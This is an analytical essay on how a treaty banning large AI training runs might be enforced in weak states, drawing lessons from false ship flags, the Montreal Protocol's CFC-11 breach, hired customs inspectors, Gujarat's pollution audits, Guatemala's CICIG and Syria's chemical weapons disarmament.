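The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, keeps a list of ships that fly a false flag. The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (2026) gives the first and third of these counts, and Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026) gives the most recent.

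| Date | Ships on the IMO's list |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 470 |
| April 2026 | 529 |
| August 2026 | 580 |
| 25 November 2026 | 587 |

The list grew by a quarter in eleven months but has barely grown since August. Almost 40 governments have reported that someone used their flag without permission.

### What made registries act

Cameroon's action against suspect ships under its flag has depended heavily on outside pressure. Raoul Sumo Tayo of the Institute for Security Studies, quoted in allAfrica's *Can Cameroon Rescue Its Flag from 'Shadow Fleet'?* (2026), said that from December 2025 about 100 ships under Cameroon's flag had links to the Russian shadow fleet, placing it among the top three countries with Russia and Sierra Leone. In June 2026, under pressure from the European Union, Cameroon decided to strike off and penalise several of the ships. European navies were also boarding tankers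 that falsely claimed its flag, as *Europe Targets Shadow Fleet Tankers Falsely Flying Cameroon Flag, Sources Say* (Irish and Saul, 2026) reported, and by early July Cameroon had removed 39 ships, well under half of Tayo's count. Tayo doubts that registration reforms will be enough to keep such operators out.

The law of the sea gives a registry's decision more force than its own government could, because any navy may board a ship that has no valid nationality. When Comoros strikes off a tanker, the French navy can chase the ship, so Comoros doesn't need a coastguard to do it. In the first half of 2026, European and British authorities boarded and detained about 13 tankers. The number of shadow vessels under false flags fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June, according to CREA figures in The Maritime Executive. The IMO's list grew over the same period, but it covers ships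 in every trade, including the large Iranian one.

Many owners responded by registering their ships under a real flag. From January 2025 to June 2026, 107 of these ships joined Russia's registry, 93 of them already under sanctions. Others take genuine but weak flags, such as those of Equatorial Guinea or Sierra Leone, before they enter European waters (PISM's *The results and limits of European states' interventions* (2026)). France detained the tanker *Boracay* in September 2025 and kept it out of service for two months, but by January it was sailing again as the *Phoenix* under the Russian flag. ICDS's *Under the Russian Flag* (2026) explains that a Russian flag removes the best legal ground for boarding. In December 2026, The Maritime Executive's *Russia Expedites Vessel Registrations as EU Cracks Down on Shadow Fleet* reported that Russia wanted to make registration quicker.

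The crackdown therefore moved ships that had relied on forgers to the protection of a powerful state, Russia. This is some progress, because Russia can no longer deny its connection to the ships, but the oil still flows. If an AI ban drove hidden clusters out of weak states, their owners might similarly look for a strong government willing to shelter them, and stronger inspectorates in the weak states would then be of little use.

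Unlike a shipowner, the owner of a data centre cannot move it to another jurisdiction by filling in a form, but can move the company that holds it. The American rule of November 2026 on AI chips depends partly on where a buyer's parent company is, which a determined buyer might be able to change. Analysts can follow a tanker through five flags because it keeps the same IMO number for life. A chip register that relied on addresses and manufacturers' serial numbers would be equally hard to escape by changing names. If a weak state hired a company to keep that register, it would do better to pay a fixed fee than a fee for each data centre the company approved.

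### Who adopts export controls

Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, also requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. States have to pass laws, guard their borders and control related equipment that they export or that passes through their ports. Nearly all have sent the Council's 1540 committee at least one report. But a government can file a report without having any working controls, and the resolution sets no penalty for lacking them.

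Researchers can partly determine whether the laggards lack capacity or interest by comparing countries. If capacity is the obstacle, richer and better-administered states should adopt more controls, whereas if interest is, states that feel threatened by these weapons should. Research of this kind, such as *Complying by Denying* (2011) by Stinnett, Early, Horne and Karreth, seems on balance to suggest that capacity is the obstacle.

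That conclusion needs some care because rich countries also make most of the equipment, belong to the supplier groups that agree on common lists, and hear more complaints from Washington when exports are diverted. Any of these could explain a correlation between wealth and export controls. Studies that count laws also count mock compliance as success. The Institute for Science and International Security in Washington tries to avoid this in its Peddling Peril Index, which scores about 200 countries and territories on enforcement and the ability to monitor trade as well as on legislation. But the ability to monitor trade is itself a form of capacity, so it would not be surprising if capable states scored well.

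Malaysia is an exception because it had the lawyers and officials to write an export control law at once but still took years. In 2003 investigators discovered that a Malaysian factory had made centrifuge parts for Libya's nuclear weapons programme. Resolution 1540 required an export control law the next year, but parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act only in 2010, evidently because Malaysia had little reason to hurry. In 2025 Malaysia based its permits for AI chips on that law. Many governments could probably extend their existing export controls to chips more quickly than they could set up a new AI agency.

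Even if lack of capacity is the main obstacle, the Council did little to remove it. A government without customs scanners or trained lawyers can ask the 1540 committee for help, and the committee passes the request on to states and organisations that might provide it, but they are free to decline.

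## The Montreal Protocol: paying for compliance and detecting breaches from the air

The Montreal Protocol is probably the best example of weak states keeping a ban on something useful. The treaty, signed in 1987, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. The best-known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which people used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Poor countries that join can count on help, because rich members pay much of what the phase-out costs them. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reported in November 2026 that members had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

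### Licences, money and a small office

Rich countries had to stop making and importing CFCs by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and by then they could buy substitutes that others had already tested.

The treaty limits each country's "consumption", which officials can calculate without visiting anyone who uses the chemicals:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Most poor countries have no factory that makes these chemicals, so they only have to control what crosses the border. Importers and exporters need a licence, and the government reports the total trade each year. This is far easier than finding every repair shop with a cylinder of CFCs, although the reported figures don't include smuggling.

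Each government usually leaves this work to a small ozone office, often a few people in the environment ministry. The treaty's Multilateral Fund pays for these offices, trains customs officers and covers the added cost of switching to other chemicals. By 2025 donors had pledged $5.14 billion and the Fund had paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. Together, countries that use little of the chemicals have received only $350 million, or about $10 million a year. Most of the money went to bigger users, whose factories needed new equipment.

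Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Once the main producers had joined, a country that stayed out would have lost its legal supply. MIRI's draft treaty would use a chip embargo in the same way.

If a country breaks its limits, the case goes to a ten-member committee. The government can report itself, another member can complain, or the Secretariat may notice a problem in the annual figures and ask for an explanation, normally due within three months. The committee then recommends a response, which can include help for the country. Usually the government agrees to a plan with yearly targets. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*, Israel, for example, reported in 2025 that it had exceeded its limit for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a milder group of chemicals that replaced many CFCs, and said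 it was preparing a plan.

Procedures of this kind can also end in the suspension of a country's rights under a treaty, as *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* points out. Russia faced some of this pressure in the 1990s. It could not meet the 1996 deadline after its economy collapsed, so the other members backed outside funding for it but restricted its exports of the chemicals. Its CFC factories closed in 2000. Chayes and Chayes could cite the funding as support for their view of compliance, and Downs and colleagues the trade restrictions for theirs.

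The official record of compliance is very good. The committee's agenda for 2026 named seven countries that were in breach or working under a plan: North Korea, Mali, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tajikistan, Zambia, Israel and Kazakhstan. That is less than 4 per cent of the treaty's 198 parties. Four others had problems with their annual reports, including Iceland, which is not a weak state. Since 2016 the treaty has also covered hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. Almost all members have met their first HFC targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

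However, these results rely mostly on governments' own reports. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA 2025), a campaign group in London, found that developing countries were ahead of schedule in phasing out HCFCs, but was concerned that production had exceeded consumption every year since 2014. Exports to rich countries, growing stocks or unrecorded sales could explain some of the difference.

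The Fund's next budget is also smaller than an expert panel estimated it would need. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The panel's estimate was between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought the sum too low, while the Secretariat considers it adequate. Given how much was left over, a lack of money may not have been what held the Fund back.

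### Somebody was making CFC-11

The treaty's most serious known breach involved CFC-11, a gas that makes insulating foam expand. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked it, but the leaks should have shrunk as less of the gas remained in them.

Scientists can check this from the air, because

emissions = change in the amount in the atmosphere + amount destroyed

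Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys a little under 2 per cent of all atmospheric CFC-11 each year. If the concentration falls more slowly than that rate implies, somebody is releasing more. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the concentration fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year until 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent.

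Changes in atmospheric circulation might have accounted for up to half of this apparent increase. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also grown by half, which pointed to a source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had begun to rise and fall each autumn with those of industrial gases from eastern Asia. Demolishing old buildings was an unlikely cause, since it should have begun in the rich countries that used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, and American emissions were falling. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

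To find out where the CFC-11 was coming from, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used frequent measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Readings at each station are steady in clean ocean air and jump when the wind has crossed a source of CFC-11. The researchers used weather data to simulate where the air had been, then searched for the map of emissions that best reproduced the jumps.

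The sources were mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, where emissions from 2014 to 2017 were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher than from 2008 to 2012 (Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*). This rise accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Nobody has located the rest, because too few stations cover the other regions.

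People on the ground identified firms that were using CFC-11. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) named 18, in ten Chinese provinces. EIA's sources had spoken to only 21 firms, and several admitted knowing that it was illegal (PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use*). The firms said that CFC-11 made better foam and was typically about $150 a tonne cheaper. EIA estimated that up to 3,500 small and medium-sized firms might have switched to it as the supply of a legal alternative, HCFC-141b, shrank (Global Insulation's *Investigation links chlorofluorocarbon rise to Chinese foam producers*). The treaty was also phasing out HCFC-141b, which may have encouraged firms to break the ban on CFC-11.

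China announced national inspections within a month of EIA's report. Reuters (2018) reported that it would send officials from the environment ministry but also ask local authorities to carry out "self-checks". The results were very different from EIA's. The ministry checked 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in the raw materials of ten, according to *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used* (Hou, 2019), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. The ministry also destroyed two illegal production sites and seized 29.9 tonnes of the gas. A centre run by the ministry argued that large-scale use was impossible because sales of legal foaming agents matched the industry's output.

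EIA's sample was small and not necessarily typical. But *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) estimated unreported production worldwide at between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year. Even at the lower figure, the ministry had seized less than half a day's output. A foam maker has good reason to speak more freely to a possible customer than to an inspector, and the local officials who did the checks may not have wanted to find much.

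Emissions nevertheless fell sharply. The table gives the estimates in the 2021 paper, which correct for changes in atmospheric circulation.

| Period | Global CFC-11 emissions (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 |
| 2014–2018 | 69,000 |
| 2018 | 70,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 |

Eastern China accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the fall, with a wide margin of error. Montzka and colleagues think stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere was probably the cause. There may have been other causes too. Emissions of two related chemicals in eastern China fell a year or two before those of CFC-11, which suggests that some illegal production had stopped before the first paper came out in May 2018. China later convicted one company, fined it about $100,000 and confiscated about $200,000 of its profits (EIA's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases*). It also introduced laboratory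 tests for CFC-11 in products.

Outsiders could therefore see that emissions had fallen without needing China's government to admit the scale of the problem or prove that it had found the culprits. An AI ban would benefit from a similar measurement.

### What the ozone treaty had in its favour

The breach happened mainly in China, which has a strong state and a large chemical industry. Weak governments could comply with the ban mostly because companies elsewhere stopped making the chemicals, which left customs officers in countries like Mali with less and less to look for. Stopping production at the source suits AI chips even better, because a small illegal workshop can make CFC-11, as several in China did, but can't make an advanced chip like Nvidia's H100.

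The other advantages apply less well to an AI ban. A refrigerator works about as well with a different gas, so few people noticed the ban on CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said in 1988 that it would stop making them, and went on to sell replacements. A hospital could keep using existing models under an AI ban and might hardly notice it either. But the companies building the most advanced systems would lose the product they are spending the most to develop and have no replacement to sell. Chip makers might be easier to persuade if they could still sell chips for permitted uses.

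The rewards for cheating were also small. At $150 a tonne, foam makers worldwide would have saved between $4 million and $15 million a year on 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes of CFC-11. The sellers also profited, but the foam makers' yearly savings were probably less than the price of 1,000 H100s, which is about $31 million. Someone who believed that a forbidden training run would produce a system far ahead of everyone else's might pay a hundred times more than those chips cost.

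In 34 years the Multilateral Fund has paid out less than the $4.6 billion that one company, Megaspeed, spent on Nvidia chips. No fund of that size could compensate the United States or China for giving up advanced AI, or outbid a foreign company that wanted to build a huge secret data centre in a poor country. Paying some producers to stop also doesn't keep others from starting. Illegal CFC factories opened in China after the Fund had paid existing ones to end production.

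But a fund could pay for what a weak state needs to do its small part. The first plans for cutting HFCs in 91 countries cost $174.5 million, or about $1.9 million per country. At that rate, chip registers in all 144 countries that the Fund has helped would cost $276 million, less than the price of 10,000 H100s. Engineers who can inspect a data centre may cost more than clerks who issue licences, so the true figure could be several times higher, but it would still be small for the governments paying it. MIRI's draft creates no such fund. The ozone offices also show that a government needs little general capacity to carry out one narrow duty when somebody else reliably pays the salaries. Mali and Zambia have had trouble meeting their duties under the treaty, but they have stayed in it, and the committee can at least see that something is wrong.

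### No gas to measure

Air measurements at the Gosan and Hateruma stations revealed a breach in China without needing Chinese permission. Computation releases no gas that could be detected this way. The nearest equivalents are a data centre's heat and electricity use, which can reveal a large site but not what it is computing.

A ban on AI would also need faster detection than air monitoring provided. CFC-11 emissions began rising in about 2013, and the first paper on the rise appeared five years later. On MIRI's assumptions, 100 H100s could do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, or 16 times the limit for a training run. The delay was tolerable for the ozone layer because the damage builds up gradually. The illegal production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 locked in foam and equipment, which will leak out over decades. Montzka and colleagues still expect any lasting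 harm to be limited if production has stopped. A finished AI model, by contrast, would be no less dangerous after its makers stopped training it.

Even for gases, monitoring has gaps. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, don't match what countries report. In November 2026 the treaty's members asked its scientific panel to analyse the mismatch further and encouraged one another to share data voluntarily. In July the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) announced $9.25 million for three pilot projects in regional air monitoring. But the November meeting could not agree on arrangements for new stations in regions that have few, partly because possible host countries worried about legal liability and control of their data. Governments will probably be even warier of equipment that records what a private data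 centre is doing.

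## Enforcement by outsiders: customs inspectors, auditors, prosecutors and disarmament teams

Some governments have hired foreign companies to inspect imports, let a commission led by a UN-appointed lawyer take part in criminal trials, or admitted teams that removed chemical weapons. Outsiders might likewise police AI chips for a state that cannot do so itself.

### Customs inspectors for hire

A corrupt customs officer can take a bribe to accept a false invoice. The importer declares that a shipment is worth less than it is, or that it contains goods with a lower tariff, and the government loses revenue. In 1985 Indonesia tried to prevent this by hiring a Swiss company to examine goods before they left the exporting country. The company's staff checked the type, quantity and value of each shipment and sent the government a report. In nearly all programmes of this kind, the importing country's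 own customs officers still collected the duty, but their superiors could compare the amount with the report. By the end of 2000, 50 countries had tried such programmes.

Yang (2008), in *Integrity for Hire*, measured whether hiring outside customs inspectors brought in more money. His data covered 104 countries between 1980 and 2000, including 19 observed both before and after they hired inspectors. Revenue from customs duties rose by 15 to 30 per cent in a programme's first five years. Revenue from other taxes hardly changed, so economic growth or a general tax reform is an unlikely explanation. The increase also remained when Yang compared only years in which the same national leader, finance minister and head of customs were in office.

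To see whether importers were lying less, he calculated

import capture ratio = imports a country records / exports to it that other countries record

The ratio rose by about 7 per cent in the first five years, though only nine of the countries with programmes had the necessary data. Epoch AI's comparison of Malaysian and Chinese server trade uses the same idea.

The inspections seem to have raised more money than they cost. Inspectors charged about 1 per cent of the value of what they inspected, so if they inspected 90 per cent of imports, their fee was about $0.90 for every $100 of imports. On Yang's lowest estimate, duties on the same $100 of imports rose from $15.25 to $17.54. That gain of $2.29 is about two and a half times the fee.

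But a government might hire inspectors just when it has decided to take smuggling seriously, and no comparison of countries can fully rule that out. *Integrity for Hire* also points out that the inspectors' reports are useless unless someone acts on them, and that some governments may hire inspectors only because international lenders insist. *Committing to civil service reform*, another study of these programmes, concludes that the programmes work best where the customs service already performs fairly well, because they make it cheaper to catch evaders. If a government tries no other remedy, hiring inspectors is likely to be more of a burden than a help.

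The same inspection would cost about $310,000 for 1,000 H100s and would give a chip register an independent count to start from. It might also depend less on the importing government than customs inspection did, because the supplier could refuse to send more chips if a ministry ignored a report that some were missing. Nobody abroad had much reason to care if customs officers ignored a report on a shipment of shoes.

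### How evasion moved in the Philippines

The Philippines hired inspectors early, but at first they covered only some imports. Between November 1989 and February 1992 they checked goods from nine Asian countries and territories, and shipments worth less than $5,000 were initially exempt. Importers split their goods into small batches or understated the value to stay below that limit. The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November.

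In *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (2008), Yang used imports from all other countries, which nobody inspected before shipment, to estimate what would have happened without the change. The table shows shares of import value.

| | Inspected countries, before | After | Other countries, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments worth $500 to $5,000 | 5.1% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Shipments to export processing zones | 4.9% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 5.7% |

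Export processing zones let manufacturers import materials duty-free, and goods going there were exempt from inspection. People in the trade told Yang that some of these goods ended up on the domestic market. After adjusting for changes in the other countries, he found that the small shipments' share of imports fell by 1.7 percentage points and the zones' share rose by 2.7. He could not detect an overall fall in evasion. Some of the firms may have moved to the zones legally, but the government lost the duty either way. After paying for the extra inspections, it was about $36.8 million worse off.

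Yang explains this with a simple model. An importer who smuggles a share *s* of its goods gains

τ*Ms* − *cs*² − *F*

where *M* is the amount imported, τ the tariff, *c* how steeply the costs and risks rise with the share smuggled, and *F* the fixed cost of setting up the route. The most profitable share is τ*M*/2*c*, which leaves a profit of (τ*M*)²/4*c* − *F*. Stricter enforcement raises *c* on one route. An importer with little duty at stake then smuggles less, but one with a lot at stake can afford the fixed cost of a safer route. Goods with high tariffs and large import volumes did in fact move to the zones the most.

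Anyone planning a forbidden training run would have a lot at stake and could pay a high fixed cost, such as buying a company already licensed to hold chips. Exemptions for free trade zones, universities or small shipments would invite the same response as in the Philippines. MIRI's draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. The Philippine government left far fewer routes open when it extended inspection to essentially all imports in March 1992.

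Outside inspectors did not permanently repair the Philippine customs service. In 2019 Abante, in *Minimizing Smuggling and Restoring Public Trust in the Philippine Bureau of Customs*, was still proposing ways to reduce bribery there. He found that officers could check the declared prices of 2 to 4 per cent of import entries and still raise more revenue, but he did not expect such improvements to last without wider reform of the organisation.

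### Auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, a court order in the Indian state of Gujarat required factories that could pollute heavily to hire private auditors. An auditor visited three times a year, measured the factory's air and water pollution and reported to the state's pollution control board. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

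However, the factory chose and paid the auditor. It paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 factories in two regions that had to have audits by private firms, and randomly assigned about half of them to new rules for two years:

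- The researchers drew each factory's auditor by lot.
- A common fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to some of the factories under the old rules and found that 29 per cent of the audit readings there falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. For particulates, a kind of air pollution, 59 per cent of plants broke the limit but auditors reported only 7 per cent as doing so, according to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013). Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at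 once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so their dishonesty under the old rules was mostly a response to how they were paid and chosen.

The factories' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for them.

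The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor paid a higher fee could take the money and still misreport if nobody repeated the readings. An auditor who feared a repeat visit would still be tempted to please the factory if it could hire someone else the next year.

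The new system also needed a regulator that would use the reports. The board had done so little with the old reports that manufacturers went to court to have the audits abolished. In 2010 the judges instead told the board to make sure the data "does not collect dust", according to a teaching case by the Harvard Kennedy School (2016). Since 2015 the state's software has assigned auditors to factories at random, so neither can choose the other.

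More inspections alone did much less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second experiment, in which the board doubled its own inspectors' visits to some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The board normally inspected half the plants less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues calculate that the inspections the board chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have, even though it had poor information about the plants.

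This need not contradict the advice to give weak regulators less discretion. Officials can sell the power to choose whom to visit, but Gujarat's two experiments concern different choices. A chip agency could use tip-offs and electricity bills to choose which buildings to inspect and still draw lots to decide which inspector goes.

Meters alone did not solve the problem either. J-PAL describes a later trial in Surat that drew on 344 factories with devices sending live readings to the board. Half joined a market that required them to hold permits for their emissions, and they polluted 20 to 30 per cent less than the others. All the factories had meters, so the difference came from having to pay for the emissions recorded.

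### A foreign investigator in Guatemala

After Guatemala's civil war ended in 1996, criminal networks with links to the army, police and politicians remained powerful, and courts seldom convicted their members. The government asked for help, and in December 2006 it signed an agreement with the United Nations (2006) to create the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG). WOLA (2015), a human rights organisation in Washington, describes CICIG as a hybrid, one of several kinds of outside help ranging from ordinary technical assistance to international tribunals.

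The UN Secretary-General chose the commissioner of the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG), foreign donors paid its costs, and the commissioner hired investigators from Guatemala and abroad. The investigators could enter state buildings, including military ones, without notice, and officials had to answer their requests. The foreign staff had immunity for their official acts. But CICIG could not prosecute anyone alone. It could file a complaint and join a Guatemalan prosecutor in a case, and Guatemalan judges decided the outcome.

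This gave CICIG some of the independence that a local prosecutor lacked. The commission also trained Guatemalans as it worked. OCCRP's *Guatemala "Captured" by Corruption* (2019) gives CICIG's final count as more than 120 major cases, 1,540 people investigated and 660 prosecuted. BusinessDay reports more than 400 convictions, and says CICIG helped establish special courts and a witness protection programme and pushed for laws that let prosecutors use phone records and plea bargains.

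CICIG may also have saved lives. Trejo and Nieto-Matiz (2023), in *Containing Large-Scale Criminal Violence Through Internationalized Prosecution*, conclude that its work with local law enforcement contributed to a lasting fall in the murder rate. They compared Guatemala with a weighted mix of other countries, chosen to represent Guatemala without CICIG. An earlier summary of the project, from the Kellogg Institute at the University of Notre Dame, estimated that CICIG saved 18,000 lives. International Crisis Group's *Saving Guatemala's Fight Against Crime and Impunity* (2018) also credits CICIG with helping murder rates fall by an average of 5 per cent a year. These figures depend on how well other countries can represent Guatemala, which had also been changing its police.

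CICIG's best-known case, in 2015, concerned a customs fraud in which importers paid a network of officials to reduce their duties. Investigators traced the network to the vice-president, Roxana Baldetti, and the president, Otto Pérez Molina. Both resigned that year after mass protests.

The next elected president, Jimmy Morales, had campaigned against corruption. CICIG and Guatemalan prosecutors then investigated his brother and son in a fraud case, and Morales himself over his campaign's financing. In 2017 he tried to expel the commissioner, Iván Velásquez, but the Constitutional Court stopped him. In 2018 he announced that he would not renew CICIG's mandate and barred Velásquez from the country. In January 2019 he declared an immediate end to the agreement, but the court again ruled against him. CICIG left when its mandate expired in September 2019.

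The agreement had made this easy, because it lasted two years at a time and continued only if both sides agreed in writing, so a president could end it by doing nothing. If Guatemala failed to cooperate, the UN's stated remedy was to end its own cooperation, which was little threat to a president who wanted CICIG gone. In a critical review, IBI Consultants add that CICIG relied on the institutions it was investigating for trustworthy partners, offices and security, and they consider this dependence incompatible with its task.

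Americas Quarterly reported that CICIG had inspired similar commissions in Honduras, El Salvador and Ecuador. The Honduran commission closed in January 2020, when the government did not renew its mandate, and El Salvador's government ended the agreement for its commission in 2021. Outside investigators seem able to achieve a great deal in a weak state until they investigate the people who can end their mandate.

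### Syria's declared chemical weapons

In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia, the Syrian government's ally, helped negotiate an alternative. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals to the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

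Bashar al-Assad's government was losing territory in a civil war when inspectors arrived. Even so, within a month they had reached 21 of the 23 sites it had declared and confirmed that Syria had disabled its declared equipment for making and filling chemical weapons. Syrian troops drove the chemicals to the port of Latakia, where Danish and Norwegian ships collected them. An American ship neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed most of the rest. The last shipment left in June 2014, more than four months late.

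The operation succeeded for much the same reasons as the removal of enriched uranium from Kazakhstan. Foreigners supplied the money and expertise, and the government chose to cooperate. Assad had a strong motive to do so, because handing over the declared stock averted air strikes that might have driven him from power.

But the declaration was incomplete. OPCW specialists spent the next decade asking about missing chemicals, munitions and laboratories. Syria amended its declaration many times, but by the time Assad fell, the inspectors had raised 26 issues and closed only seven. In April 2017 sarin killed about 90 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the government responsible. Later that year Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate, as it later did with the panel on North Korea.

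Government forces also turned to chlorine. The convention bans its use as a weapon, but Syria could keep it for purposes such as treating water, so removing the declared stock left plenty of chlorine in the country. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a government helicopter dropped the chlorine cylinders that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018. As with the Philippine importers, stopping one method encouraged another. AI chips are more like chlorine than sarin, since a country would keep many of them for permitted uses.

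Assad lost power in December 2024. In 2025 the new authorities invited the OPCW back and gave it access to sites, documents and people that the old government had withheld. The OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, several times the number Assad had declared. Inspectors began to visit them that year, but the work was slow. Some sites were dangerous to enter, and Israeli air strikes after Assad's fall may have destroyed evidence at others.

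Inspectors can confirm that everything on a list has been destroyed without knowing whether the list is complete. The OPCW had no independent figure for how much sarin Syria had made. Enforcers of an AI ban could start from manufacturers' delivery records. If those showed 6,000 chips delivered to a country and its government publicly surrendered 5,000, it would still have to explain where the other 1,000 had gone. Smuggled chips would be missing from the country's import records, though, and the manufacturer might only know the country where it first sold them.

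### Who pays, who can dismiss and who loses

The four cases differ in how much local skill the outsiders needed, but other differences explain their results better.

| | Who paid | Who could end the outsiders' work | Where evasion could move | What the host's leaders stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs inspection | Usually the importing government | The importing government | Exempt zones and small shipments | Little, unless they shared in the bribes; they gained revenue |
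| Gujarat audits | A common fund | The state's regulator, but not the factory | Cleaner running on the day of a visit | Little |
| CICIG | Foreign donors | The president | Less closely watched institutions | Their offices and their liberty |
| Syria | Mostly foreign governments | Assad, by refusing access | Hidden stocks and chlorine | A weapon they wanted to keep |

An inspector should not depend on the firm she inspects for her fee or her next job. The best evidence that removing this dependence works comes from Gujarat. Under MIRI's draft, members of the Executive Council, rather than data centre owners, would fund the international inspectors. But the draft also lets the host country keep considerable power over its own national agency, whose staff would face the same problem as bank supervisors whom politicians can transfer or dismiss.

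Gujarat's 20 per cent re-checks might not be enough for chips. An inspector with no scruples takes a bribe if

bribe > chance of detection × loss if detected

The owner of 1,000 H100s could offer an inspector 1 per cent of their price, or $310,000. If the chance of detection were 20 per cent, only a loss of more than $1.55 million would deter her, far more than any salary she could forfeit. An inspector who lied about ten sites would have an 89 per cent chance of at least one re-check (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but a single lie could be enough to hide a forbidden training run. Re-checking every large site would be safer, as would sending two inspectors from rival countries together so that the owner has to bribe both. The second visit would also have to come quickly, because chips can leave by lorry during the ten days that typically passed between visits in Gujarat.

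The other two conditions are harder to design for. A treaty can name an inspectorate that no single host may dismiss, but a government that controls the roads and the airport can always keep inspectors out. The treaty can, however, change what a government loses by doing so. Morales lost little when CICIG left. If chip deliveries and cloud services stopped automatically whenever a country expelled its inspectors, without a vote that an ally could veto, a president would lose something immediately. That would strongly deter a country that hoped to host more data centres, but only weakly deter a ruler who already had all the chips he wanted.

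In most weak states a ban would probably not affect the ruler's interests at first, because no one close to him would own a large cluster. Inspectors would then be in the same position as CICIG in its early years. That could change quickly if a foreign company made the ruler's son a partner in a new data centre.

### The objection from sovereignty

Many people would object to enforcement by outsiders even if it worked. Foreigners who search buildings and help bring prosecutions are using powers that citizens expect their own government to hold, and voters cannot remove these foreigners from their posts. In much of Africa and Asia, the idea also reminds people of colonial rule. Robert Hart, a British official, ran China's customs service for decades. The service was efficient and honest by the standards of the time, but many Chinese came to resent it as a sign of their country's subjection.

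In *Sharing Sovereignty* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that a recognised government can use its sovereignty to sign a contract to run part of the state jointly with outsiders. The government's consent distinguishes this from a protectorate, and because the contract covers only one function, the government keeps control of the rest. From 2006, for example, Liberia let foreign experts countersign spending at its port, airport and other public bodies. Donors had pressed for the programme after widespread theft. A similar rule could require a foreign inspector's signature before any large batch of chips changed hands.

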